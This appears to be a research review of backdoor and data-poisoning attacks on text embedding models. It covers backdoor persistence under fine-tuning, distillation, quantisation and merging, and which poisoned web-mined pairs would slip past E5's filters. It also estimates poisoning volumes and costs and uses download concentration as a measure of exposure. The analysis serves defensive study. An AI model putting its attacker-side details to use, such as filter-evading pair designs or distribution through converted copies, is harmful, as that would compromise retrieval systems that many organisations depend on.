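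In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), Han, Sun and colleagues report a result closer to that of Xu's team. They fine-tuned contrastively trained image encoders on a small clean dataset. The encoders kept their backdoors and, because they overfitted the small dataset, lost accuracy on ordinary images.

### Learning rate, model size and which weights the user trains

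The clearest evidence on learning rates comes from *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studied language models that reason in vectors instead of words. The researchers trained a backdoored model on clean data for 25 passes with different settings, including weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.

| Learning rate | Success with no weight decay | With decay of 0.01 | With decay of 0.1 |
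|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

The highest learning rate weakened the backdoor a lot, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 99% or above. The effect of weight decay is less clear, because more of the backdoor survived with a little decay than with none, and each figure comes from only 100 test cases. Xu and colleagues trained their retriever at a learning rate of 0.00002, within the range where this backdoor survived. Retrievers are different models and may have a different threshold, but a higher learning rate is an obvious setting to test on them.

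Evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain backdoors better. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested the BadNet-CE attack on two Qwen2.5 language models. After clean fine-tuning, its persistence was 91% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that larger models retained a backdoor better. The two studies planted their backdoors at different stages, which may explain the disagreement, so neither establishes a rule for embedding models.

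Whether further training removes a backdoor can depend on which weights the user trains. *Poison-then-Hide* reports that Latent Backdoor, an older attack on image encoders, dropped from 99% success to 0% when the user trained every layer instead of keeping some frozen. Many organisations train only small adapters to save memory. This leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, so they cannot count on adapter training to remove a backdoor.

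Hard negatives could also make a model forget the backdoor faster, because they produce larger updates when the model can't easily distinguish them from the right passage. No published study appears to have tested this with clean data. But *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* found that with poisoned data, hard negatives made retrievers more susceptible to the attack.

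### A backdoor in the base encoder before contrastive pretraining

Xu and colleagues started from a finished retriever. An attacker could instead poison a general encoder, which another group would then train into an embedding model using hundreds of millions of text pairs. No published study appears to have tested whether a backdoor survives that training. BadCSE does not test this, because Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor during contrastive training and then froze the encoder.

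The scale of the training suggests that many backdoors would fade. E5's first stage used about 270 million pairs, nearly 10,000 times as many as the clean dataset in Xu's test. At 32,768 pairs per update, one pass takes about 8,200 updates. Even a string that occurs in one question per million would appear in about 270 questions.

The content of the pairs could nevertheless protect a backdoor of POR's type, although this is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the trigger is a rare name and a training pair consists of a web page's title and body. If only the title contains the name, the model maps the title to the attacker's fixed vector *V* and the body to a normal vector, and the mismatch produces a strong correction. If both contain the name, the model maps both to *V*. Their similarity is then 1, the maximum, so training corrects almost nothing unless another text in the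 batch also contains the name.

A rare name in a title usually appears in the body too, so a large share of the pairs with the trigger might do nothing to remove the backdoor. A common trigger lacks this protection because it would appear in many of the pairs in a batch of 32,768. The texts containing it would all have the same vector, and the loss would push the non-matching ones apart.

A backdoor might also survive one training recipe but not another, since Yao and colleagues found that retrieval training changed a Llama-based model much more than it changed DPR.

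Two studies of language models are the nearest comparisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers continued pretraining versions of a backdoored model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed poisoned and clean data. All the versions had worked almost perfectly at the start, so an attack's initial success rate is a poor guide to its durability.

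*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor through a full training pipeline, in which 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and three stages of clean training followed. The researchers tried two poison designs. One produced a backdoor that survived in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. Attack success was low immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of user messages, and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught it to them.

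If encoders behave the same way, testing only the base encoder could miss a backdoor that works in the finished embedding model. However, the figures are skewed in the attacker's favor because the model gets 32 attempts per test case. An embedding model normally returns the same vector each time, so repeating a question wouldn't change the result.

### Distilled, compressed and merged copies

A backdoor could also reach users through a derivative model made by distillation rather than ordinary fine-tuning. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and what it inherits depends largely on the training texts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested several earlier backdoors in language models and found that none reached the student, because the training data did not contain the triggers and the teacher therefore never displayed the backdoored behaviour.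 It then presents triggers designed to survive distillation.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in image models. Ordinary backdoors used parts of the network that were nearly inactive on clean images and mostly failed to transfer to the student model. Backdoors tied to features of clean images could transfer, depending on which images the student learned from.

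Han and colleagues use distillation as a defence. They start a student model from random weights, so it inherits nothing directly from the suspect encoder, and train it to copy the encoder's responses to clean images. This greatly reduced the success of two attacks while using less than 5% of the clean data. For a search system, the defender would have to keep the trigger out of the training texts, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown and may be an ordinary word.

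The closest evidence on text embeddings comes from the EmbMarker watermark, which uses moderately common words as triggers. In *Are You Copying My Model?*, the copied model learned a general pattern from weaker examples, so it responded strongly to texts with four trigger words even when its training data contained no such texts. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng et al., 2024) showed that a copier can remove this watermark and still obtain useful embeddings. The same method may not remove a malicious backdoor, because a copier who expects EmbMarker knows what kind of pattern to look for.

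Compression appears to offer less protection than distillation. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it slightly. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors kept success rates above 90% in both 8-bit and 4-bit models. The five detection methods tested found backdoors in two of ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits. There appears to be no published test on text embedding models, although people often publish compressed versions of them. Anyone checking a compressed model would do better to examine the full-precision original as well.

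Merging combines the weights of several models that share a starting point. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) writes the result as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

where θ<sub>pre</sub> is the shared starting model, Δθ<sub>merged</sub> combines the changes that each contributor made to it, and λ scales them. Suppose someone averages four models, one of which has a backdoor. If the other three left the relevant weights alone, the attacker's change shrinks to a quarter of its size. That may or may not be enough to disable it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack designed to get a backdoor through this step in language models, and earlier work did the same for image encoders. No published study appears to have tested merged text embedding models.

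Averaging does not dilute a backdoor that is already in the starting weights, θ<sub>pre</sub>, because the formula carries those weights over in full. Only the contributors' own training could have weakened it. This is the relevant case for a model such as Qwen3 Embedding. Its developers merged several checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run, so all of them descend from one language model.

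## Experiments and cost estimates on poisoning web-mined text pairs

An honest publisher can release a backdoored embedding model if someone has tampered with the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the data and the victim runs the training. In model poisoning, the attacker also runs the training, as with POR and BadCSE.

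A data poisoner has much less control. They cannot choose the loss, keep the vectors of clean texts close to those of a frozen copy, or test the finished model before its release. But they don't have to persuade anyone to download a stranger's checkpoint, because the backdoored model comes from a publisher that people already trust.

### Where the text pairs come from

Developers get most of their text pairs from the structure of existing text, such as a forum post and a reply, a question and its answer, a page's title and its body, or a scientific paper and a paper it cites. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) also lists translated sentences, and prompts with their responses. There are so many pairs that nobody reads them to check that the two texts match.

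The table compares the sources that Wang and colleagues list for E5's pairs with those that *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) lists for its model. Both columns count the pairs left after filtering.

| Source | E5 | Nomic Embed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 90 million (33%) | 56.9 million (24%) |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 69 million (25%) | – |
| Reddit | 60 million (22%) | 65.0 million (28%) |
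| Wikipedia | 24 million (9%) | 6.1 million (3%) |
| Stack Exchange | 19 million (7%) | 0.2 million (0.1%) |
| News | 3 million (1%) | 1.4 million (0.6%) |
| PAQ, machine-written questions about Wikipedia | – | 53.0 million (23%) |
| Amazon reviews | – | 38.7 million (16%) |
| Other | 6 million (2%) | 13.4 million (6%) |

Some of these sources are much easier to add text to than others. Anyone with an account can post on Reddit, and in Nomic's Reddit data the title and body of a single post make a pair, so an attacker wouldn't need anyone to reply. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, might include pages from any website an attacker runs. Anyone can edit Wikipedia too, but its editors undo most vandalism quickly. To add scientific pairs, an attacker would have to publish a paper, although a paper with 50 references could supply 50 citation pairs.

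Reddit is even more prominent in the training data for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular embedding model. The model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, lists 726 million pairs of Reddit comments. That is 62% of the 1.17 billion total given in Codesota's copy of the card, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. Three sets of scientific pairs, listed in a copy of the card's table on GitHub, make up another 18%.

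Most of that collection probably never reached the model. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* page describes this model family as trained on all available data, more than a billion pairs. According to the model card, however, training took 100,000 steps with 1,024 pairs each, which comes to 102 million pairs, less than 9% of the collection. On average, a planted pair would therefore have had less than a 9% chance of being used, though the chance varied because the developers sampled some datasets more heavily than others. E5's training went through its filtered pairs about two and a half times, so it would have used each planted pair that passed the filter more than once.

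The developers also share data. Nussbaum's team assembled 29 datasets and links to a public Hugging Face collection that Wang's team used for some of E5's smaller sources. One tampered dataset could therefore affect several models from unrelated publishers. The exposure of other models is hard to estimate. Nussbaum's team notes, for example, that GTE's developers did not give details of their pretraining sources.

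### E5's filters, step by step

Wang and colleagues first used simple rules to drop Reddit comments longer than 4,096 characters or with a score below 1, and web passages to which a language model assigned low probability. Reddit counts an author's own vote, so a new comment starts with a score of 1 and passes the score rule unless other people vote it down. The probability rule might catch random letter strings, but it would let ordinary sentences through.

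These rules left 1.3 billion pairs. The team then applied a consistency filter, which keeps a pair only if an embedding model agrees that its two texts belong together:

1. Train an embedding model on all 1.3 billion pairs.
2. Choose a pool of one million random passages.
3. For each pair, use the model to rank the pair's own passage against the pool by similarity to the query.
4. Keep the pair only if its own passage comes first or second.

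Suppose someone asks on a forum whether a museum opens on Sundays. A reply giving the opening hours would probably pass, because few of a million random passages fit the question better, while "Same question here" would probably fail.

The filter kept about 270 million pairs, or 21%. Nussbaum's team used the same top-two rule and kept half of their 470 million pairs, but they scored them with gte-base, a finished model from the GTE family. They had found that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the developers of an earlier Jina model had used for filtering, regularly discarded correct pairs whose texts shared few words. *MOSAIC* (2025) also filtered pairs with gte-base, to adapt a model to a specialised field.

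Filtering text pairs can improve search results, so developers have reason to do it even if they never think about attackers. When Wang's team trained on one million pairs, filtering raised the average score on six search benchmarks from 34.9 to 40.7. With the full collection, filtering raised the score from 50.0 to 51.6, even though it left only about a quarter of the data.

### Which planted pairs would pass

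Wang and colleagues built the filter to remove noise and did not test it against an attacker, so the following is a derivation. It assumes that the random pool comes from the same mined collection.

| Planted pair | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A question containing a trigger, with a passage on an unrelated subject | Removed, unless the filter model has learned the trigger |
| A question with a false answer on the right subject | Kept |
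| A question and its correct passage, with the trigger added to both | Kept |
| A title and body about the same invented name | Kept |

An unrelated passage ranks no better than a random one, so its chance of reaching the top two is about two in a million. If someone planted 27,000 pairs with unrelated passages, probably none would survive. This rules out the most direct way to plant a backdoor, which is to label one passage as the match for every question that contains the trigger.

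E5's version of the filter may miss poisoned pairs because the filter model trains on the same 1.3 billion pairs that it later scores. Wang and colleagues rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. That works for random mistakes, but thousands of pairs that link one trigger to one passage form a regular pattern, which the filter model might learn early. It would then rank the attacker's passage first and keep the pairs.

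A filter model trained earlier on other data, such as gte-base, would not have this weakness unless the attacker had poisoned that data too. But developers would then have to trust another upstream model, and a backdoor in gte-base could let the attacker's pairs through. Nussbaum's team also used gte-base to choose hard negatives for fine-tuning.

Planting many versions of one passage could partly undermine the attack, because each version lowers the others' chances of ranking highly. The pool contains about one in 1,300 of the mined passages, so about ten of 13,000 versions would end up in it. If all the versions match a question about equally well, any one of them has only a 2 in 11 chance of ranking in the top two.

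The filter tests whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether they are true, so false answers pass easily. They are of limited use to an attacker, though, because a false answer in the training data does harm only if it changes which passages a search ranks first. Pairs with a trigger in both texts are more worrying, because researchers have built a working backdoor from them.

### Grammar errors as triggers

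In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) poisoned 20% of the training pairs for the DPR retriever. They added grammar errors to both the question and its correct passage, copying mistakes that learners of English make in essays. This is called a "clean-label" attack because each question kept its correct match. A person checking the pairs would see bad grammar but no wrong answers. Another version of the paper is titled *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*.

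The retriever had learned to associate ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. To exploit this, the researchers added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the searched collection. The table shows how often the top five results included the correct passage or at least one altered passage.

| Dataset | Correct passage, clean model, clean questions | Correct passage, backdoored model, clean questions | Altered passage, backdoored model, clean questions | Altered passage, backdoored model, ungrammatical questions |
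|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 59.5% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9% | 68.9% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 1.5% | 52.2% |

The poisoning rate of "only 0.048%" in the abstract is the share of the searched collection that was altered. The share of training pairs that were poisoned was about 400 times higher. The researchers also tried poisoning from 5% to 50% of the training pairs. The attack's success mostly rose with that share, though not between 15% and 30%.

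Ungrammatical questions might retrieve some ungrammatical passages even with a clean model, but Long and colleagues do not report how often this happens in their main results, which use DPR. They do report it for Contriever, where an altered passage reached the top five for 1.6% of ungrammatical questions with the clean model and 8.9% with the backdoored one. The backdoor therefore seems to cause most of the effect.

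The attack is broad but imprecise, since it counts as a success if any of the 10,000 altered passages appears, whatever the question was about. The attacker also needs access to both the searched collection and the training data. Rewriting each question with ChatGPT before the search removed the errors and cut the success rate in one test from 6.6% to 0.1%. However, this adds a step to every search and can change the question's meaning.

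### Why hard negatives made the attack stronger

Developers use hard negatives to improve a retriever, but Long and colleagues found that training with them also made it easier to poison. Their hard negatives were passages that the keyword method BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The table shows how often an altered passage reached the top five on WebQuestions for each type of negative used in training.

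| Negatives for each question | Clean questions | Ungrammatical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 63 from the batch without the poisoned ones, 64 hard | 7.2% | 50.1% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 128 hard | 14.5% | 59.9% |

When 20% of the pairs are poisoned, about 25 of the 127 in-batch negatives also contain grammar errors. The model then can't identify the correct passage by its errors alone, and the loss pushes the poisoned question away from other ungrammatical passages. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text. If all the negatives are clean, the errors alone identify the correct passage, so the model learns to rely on them.

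The third row supports this account. Removing only the poisoned passages from the batch negatives raised success from 10.3% to 50.1%. Training on hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because altered passages appeared for 14.5% of clean questions.

In web-scale training, a low poisoning rate might offset the protection that E5 ought to get from using no hard negatives in its contrastive pretraining. If an attacker poisoned 0.01% of the pairs, a batch of 32,768 would contain only about three poisoned ones, so nearly all the negatives would lack the trigger, much as in the third row. Each poisoned pair might then train the trigger into the model more effectively than at a 20% rate. However, there would be far fewer poisoned pairs, and a question that already matches its passage well produces only a small update.

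Nomic draws each training batch from a single source instead of mixing sources. If all the planted pairs were on Reddit, they would appear together in a batch about 3.6 times as often as with mixed batches, which would weaken the trigger somewhat.

Web text can enter the later fine-tuning stage too. Nomic's fine-tuning data include about 200,000 Reddit pairs, or 12% of the total. Nussbaum's team gave these pairs randomly chosen negatives, which would rarely contain an attacker's trigger. Fine-tuning also uses much less data than the earlier stage, so the same number of planted pairs would make up a larger share.

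### What it costs to alter web-scale data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get altered content into a training set. Their best-known estimate is that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

Poisoning LAION-400M is cheap because the dataset is a list of web addresses and captions, and its users download the images themselves. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made. Anyone can buy one and serve different images under the old captions, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. They found that $1,000 would buy domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, that budget would have bought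 domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

The $60 figure does not apply to text pairs. E5 and Nomic Embed trained on stored text, so buying a domain afterwards would not change their training data. Someone could buy an expired domain and fill it with new pages before the next crawl, but the study does not estimate what that would cost. The image attack also happens after the dataset's developers have finished their checks, whereas E5's filter examines the same text the model trains on.

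Another attack in the study is closer to text mining. Wikipedia releases copies of all its articles twice a month, and these preserve each article's text at the moment of copying, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker who timed their edits well could get 6.5% of them into the English copy. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable, with rates of up to 25.3%.

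The estimate does not account for blocked accounts and edit limits, so nobody could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice. To get 675 altered passages into a copy at that rate, an attacker would need about 10,400 edits if each changed one passage, and editors would very likely notice. Fewer edits might be enough, because one edit can change several sections and E5 makes a separate pair from each. The attack also works only on future copies, and E5 used a version of Wikipedia that other researchers had already released.

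Dataset developers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, but checking images against them discards a lot of harmless data. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it.

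Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets and found none.

### How few samples were enough in other models

The closest large-scale evidence comes from CLIP, the image-caption model. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports poisoning CLIP models trained on 3 million and 15 million pairs without a statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues cite 0.01% as the share of poisoned data that such attacks often require, which is 300 pairs out of 3 million. The *CleanCLIP* experiments poisoned 1,500 images out of 3 million, or 0.05%.

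In those attacks, the attacker controls both the image and the caption. Carlini and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker can replace images but not captions, on the roughly 400 million pairs of LAION-400M. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the data, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In a similar test, the model classified a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

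That experiment targets one image chosen in advance and has no trigger that works on other inputs. The equivalent in search would be a single question that retrieves the wrong passage. A backdoor that responds to a trigger in any question is a more ambitious goal, so 0.00025% is probably too low an estimate for it.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents, designed to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If embedding models behaved the same way, a larger training set would give no extra protection, and 250 poisoned pairs might be enough to plant a backdoor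 even among 270 million.

Evidence from October 2026 suggests that more complex behaviour is harder to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million of 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded at the end of the training pipeline, with the more effective type of poisoned document.

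| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: file paths containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, about as much text as four novels. All three models trained on the same amount of data, so larger size seems to have made the models more vulnerable. The E5 models are smaller than any of these, with between 33 and 330 million parameters, but newer embedding models can be much larger.

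The more effective documents state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note that a certain path requires a certain command. A language model can learn such a rule and act on it later, but an embedding model produces only vectors, so there is no obvious reason a written rule would change how it ranks passages.

### What these rates mean for 270 million pairs

The table converts the poisoning rates from these experiments into numbers of pairs in a dataset the size of E5's. The last column shows how many pairs an attacker would have had to post per day over the period covered by E5's Reddit data, which runs from 2018 to August 2022, or about 1,700 days.

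| Experiment | Poisoned share | Pairs out of 270 million | Pairs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, main test | 20% | 54 million | 32,000 |
| Long and colleagues, lowest rate | 5% | 13.5 million | 7,900 |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, main test | 0.1% of tokens | 270,000 | 160 |
| Backdoors in CLIP | 0.01% | 27,000 | 16 |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, lowest rate | 0.0005% of tokens | 1,350 | 0.8 |
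| Carlini and colleagues, one chosen image | 0.00025% | 675 | 0.4 |
| The near-constant-number study | 250 documents | 250 | 0.15 |

One person could easily post 675 pairs by hand. Posting 27,000 at 16 a day would take more than four and a half years, which is tedious for a person but simple for a program that writes posts with a language model. Posting the grammar attack's 54 million pairs is infeasible, since that is 90% as many as E5 took from all of Reddit.

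These numbers apply only if every planted pair survives the filter. If the filter removed planted pairs as often as ordinary ones, the attacker would need 4.8 times as many, or 130,000 instead of 27,000. That would be 76 a day, and moderators would probably notice a single account posting that much. Well-matched pairs should survive more often than the average Reddit reply, so the real number could be much closer to 27,000.

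Publishing so many pairs would be easier on a website than on a forum, because a website's owner can put up thousands of pages at once and nobody can vote them down. It is uncertain how many of those pages Common Crawl would collect and how many would pass the filters for duplicates and improbable text.

None of these experiments poisoned the contrastive pretraining of a text embedding model, so applying their poisoning rates to E5 is untested. Long and colleagues did poison a text retriever, but with small labelled datasets and a very high rate. The CLIP attacks used low rates, but their triggers were changes to images. The language models learned to predict text, which is a different task from matching it. Even if an embedding model learned a backdoor during pretraining, the supervised stage that follows might weaken it.

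A direct test would not be especially expensive. Nussbaum and colleagues released their data and code, and their contrastive pretraining took three and a half days on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Researchers could add planted pairs to the unfiltered data, count how many of them the filter removes, and train the model on the remaining data.

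## Download counts and surveys: how many systems share the same embedding models

The harm from a backdoored checkpoint depends on how many systems run it. No public register lists those systems, so estimates usually start from Hugging Face's download counters, which cover the previous 30 days. In July 2026, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received more than a third of all embedding-model downloads. However, the counters record file requests, and far fewer organisations make those requests than the totals suggest.

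### The shares of the top one, five and ten models

Text embedding models on Hugging Face usually carry one of two task labels. The label for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is "sentence similarity" and the one for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is "feature extraction", although people use both models for search. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, analysed the 3,000 most-downloaded models of every kind on 9 July 2026. Together they had 2.81 billion downloads, of which 17.5% went to sentence similarity and 6.8% to feature extraction. The total for the two labels is therefore

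$$(0.175+0.068)\times 2{,}810\text{ million}\approx 683\text{ million}$$

Of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million, or 37%.

Counts for the other leading models come from listings on Hugging Face, Qwen's model card, and Huggngfaecbro's *Embedding*, a user's collection on the hub. Three other sites copy the hub's figures: AI Tools (*sentence similarity models* and *feature extraction models*), Mixpeek (*Feature Extraction Models*), and Endor Labs (*intfloat/multilingual-e5-small* and *sentence-transformers/all-mpnet-base-v2*). All the counts appear to date from 2026, but most have no exact date. The second count in a table row shows how much the figure can vary.

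| Model | Downloads in 30 days (millions) | Another count (millions) | Running share of 683 million | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 255.4 | 240.0 | 37% | Friedman; AI Tools |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 49.1 | 34.4 | 45% | Mixpeek; AI Tools |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 52% | Hugging Face; AI Tools |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 36.5 | 20.6 | 57% | AI Tools; Endor Labs |
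| bge-m3 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 62% | Huggngfaecbro; AI Tools |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 64% | Huggngfaecbro; Hugging Face |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 14.7 | – | 66% | Mixpeek |
| multilingual-e5-small | 11.9 | – | 68% | Endor Labs |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10.8 | 7.0 | 70% | Hugging Face; Qwen |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 9.3 | – | 71% | Mixpeek |

The top model has 37% of the downloads, the top five have 62% and the top ten have 71%. With the lower count for every model, the shares are 35%, 53% and 60%. Several well-known models rank lower, including the larger multilingual E5 with 7.2 million downloads and Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 2.4 million. On AI Tools' list, GTE-large had 1.4 million and the first EmbeddingGemma ranked below it.

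These shares are approximate. A model missing from the listings could belong in the lower half of the table. The total includes some models that do not embed text, because people also use the "feature extraction" label for speech models, and this makes the shares slightly too low. The total also leaves out every model with fewer than about 71,000 downloads, which makes the shares slightly too high.

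Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured concentration across the whole hub with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how competitive a market is. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

The index is 1 if one model gets every download and close to 0 if thousands of models share them equally. For embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 contributes 0.374² = 0.14 and the other nine add about 0.02, for a total of roughly 0.16. Six models with equal shares would give almost the same value.

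Downloads are even more concentrated by publisher. Three of the ten models come from the sentence-transformers account, which grew out of a research group in Darmstadt, Germany, and make up 50% of embedding downloads. The four BGE models, published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), make up another 16%. Anyone who controlled both publishers' accounts could therefore alter the models behind about two-thirds of the downloads, or 56% by the lower counts.

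*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that sentence-transformers is the most-downloaded account on the hub. This analysis also appears to be the source of the figure cited by Dai and colleagues that text encoders make up over 45% of downloads. The 45% covers only the 50 most-downloaded publishers, which receive 80% of all downloads, so their encoders make up about 36% of the hub's total. Both percentages include classifiers and general encoders such as BERT as well as embedding models.

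A widely repeated figure for downloads across the whole hub seems to be a mistake. Hugging Face (2026) states that the 200 most-downloaded models receive 49.6% of all downloads, but Longpre and colleagues give that percentage for 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Downloads are still very concentrated, with 1.5% of model repositories receiving 99.2% of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a later report by the company.

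### How many downloads go to derivatives

An attacker who cannot get into an official account can publish an altered copy of the model. In May 2025, *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* counted how many of the previous month's downloads went to derivative models. The table shows five of the paper's eight categories.

| Type of model | Models | Derivatives among them | Downloads (millions) | Share going to derivatives | Fine-tuned | Quantised |
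|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | 13,839 | 233 | 40.8 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 2.75% |
| Text generation | 226,000 | 72,681 | 220.4 | 37.6% | 22.29% | 15.04% |
| Text-to-image | 76,372 | 47,327 | 27.5 | 13.6% | 7.68% | 2.55% |
| Speech-to-text | 24,261 | 7,438 | 46.5 | 8.2% | 7.88% | 0.29% |
| Image classification | 17,454 | 4,377 | 222.5 | 0.6% | 0.13% | 0.51% |

People who download feature-extraction models mostly choose originals. Only 1.24 million downloads were of derivatives, and about nine-tenths of those were of quantised versions. Among text-generation models, an individual's quantised copy can be almost as popular as the original. One such copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, while Microsoft's own version had 316,000.

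The 3% figure leaves out much of the embedding market. In a Hugging Face listing from spring 2025, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 89.8 million downloads, more than twice the total for all 13,839 feature-extraction models. The count therefore cannot include models labeled "sentence similarity". Those models received more than twice as many downloads as feature-extraction models in July 2026.

The count also seems to miss many derivatives. Dai and colleagues found more than 420 fine-tuned and compressed versions of BGE-M3, but the table lists 233 derivatives for the whole category. Many of the BGE-M3 versions probably have the other label, as BGE-M3 itself does. Publishers also don't always declare a parent model. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators partly because Hugging Face's metadata often omits such details.

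Converted copies can reach a large audience. Mixpeek lists 4.1 million downloads for the Xenova account's version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is made for transformers.js, a library that runs models in JavaScript. That is 1.6% of the original's count, but more than three times the derivative downloads in the May 2025 survey. Supabase, a database company, is among the 50 most-downloaded publishers mainly because of its copy of gte-small.

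People download these copies because they meet a technical need. By contrast, a plain re-upload of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by another Hugging Face user had 18 downloads in a month. An attacker who wants people to use an altered copy would therefore do better to offer a missing file format than to copy a famous name. Third parties already make most of the conversions for some model families. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen made only 54 of them.

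### What the counter measures

Friedman explains that Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only information about it. Programs often send a HEAD request to check whether their stored copy is current. A server that restarts 50 times a day can therefore add 50 downloads without fetching the weights again. Automated software tests also inflate the count, because they often start on an empty machine and fetch the model each time.

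Using internal records and counting at most one download per user per day, Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that the public counters stood at 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025. That is an average of about 20 public downloads for each deduplicated download. Longpre and colleagues' introduction gives a lower total of 1.7 billion, which would raise the ratio to 27.

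If the ratio of 20 applied to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, its 255 million downloads would fall to about 12 million a month, or roughly 400,000 users on an average day. The real number is probably lower, since Hugging Face notes that automated systems especially inflate the counts of small models. A "user" in these records may also be one of many machines owned by the same company.

The rapid growth in download counts also points to automation. Monthly downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rose from 89.8 million in spring 2025 to 155 million in early 2026 and 255 million in July 2026. Downloads of nomic-embed-text-v1.5 roughly quadrupled within months. Such jumps are much easier to explain by a few large automated systems than by equally fast growth in the number of organisations using the models.

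Pepy.tech's page for *sentence-transformers*, the main software library for running these models, recorded 22.3 million installations in 30 days in November 2026, including automated ones. That is about one for every 11 downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in July. Some users load the model with other software, so this ratio cannot precisely correct the download count, but it makes hundreds of millions of separate users very unlikely.

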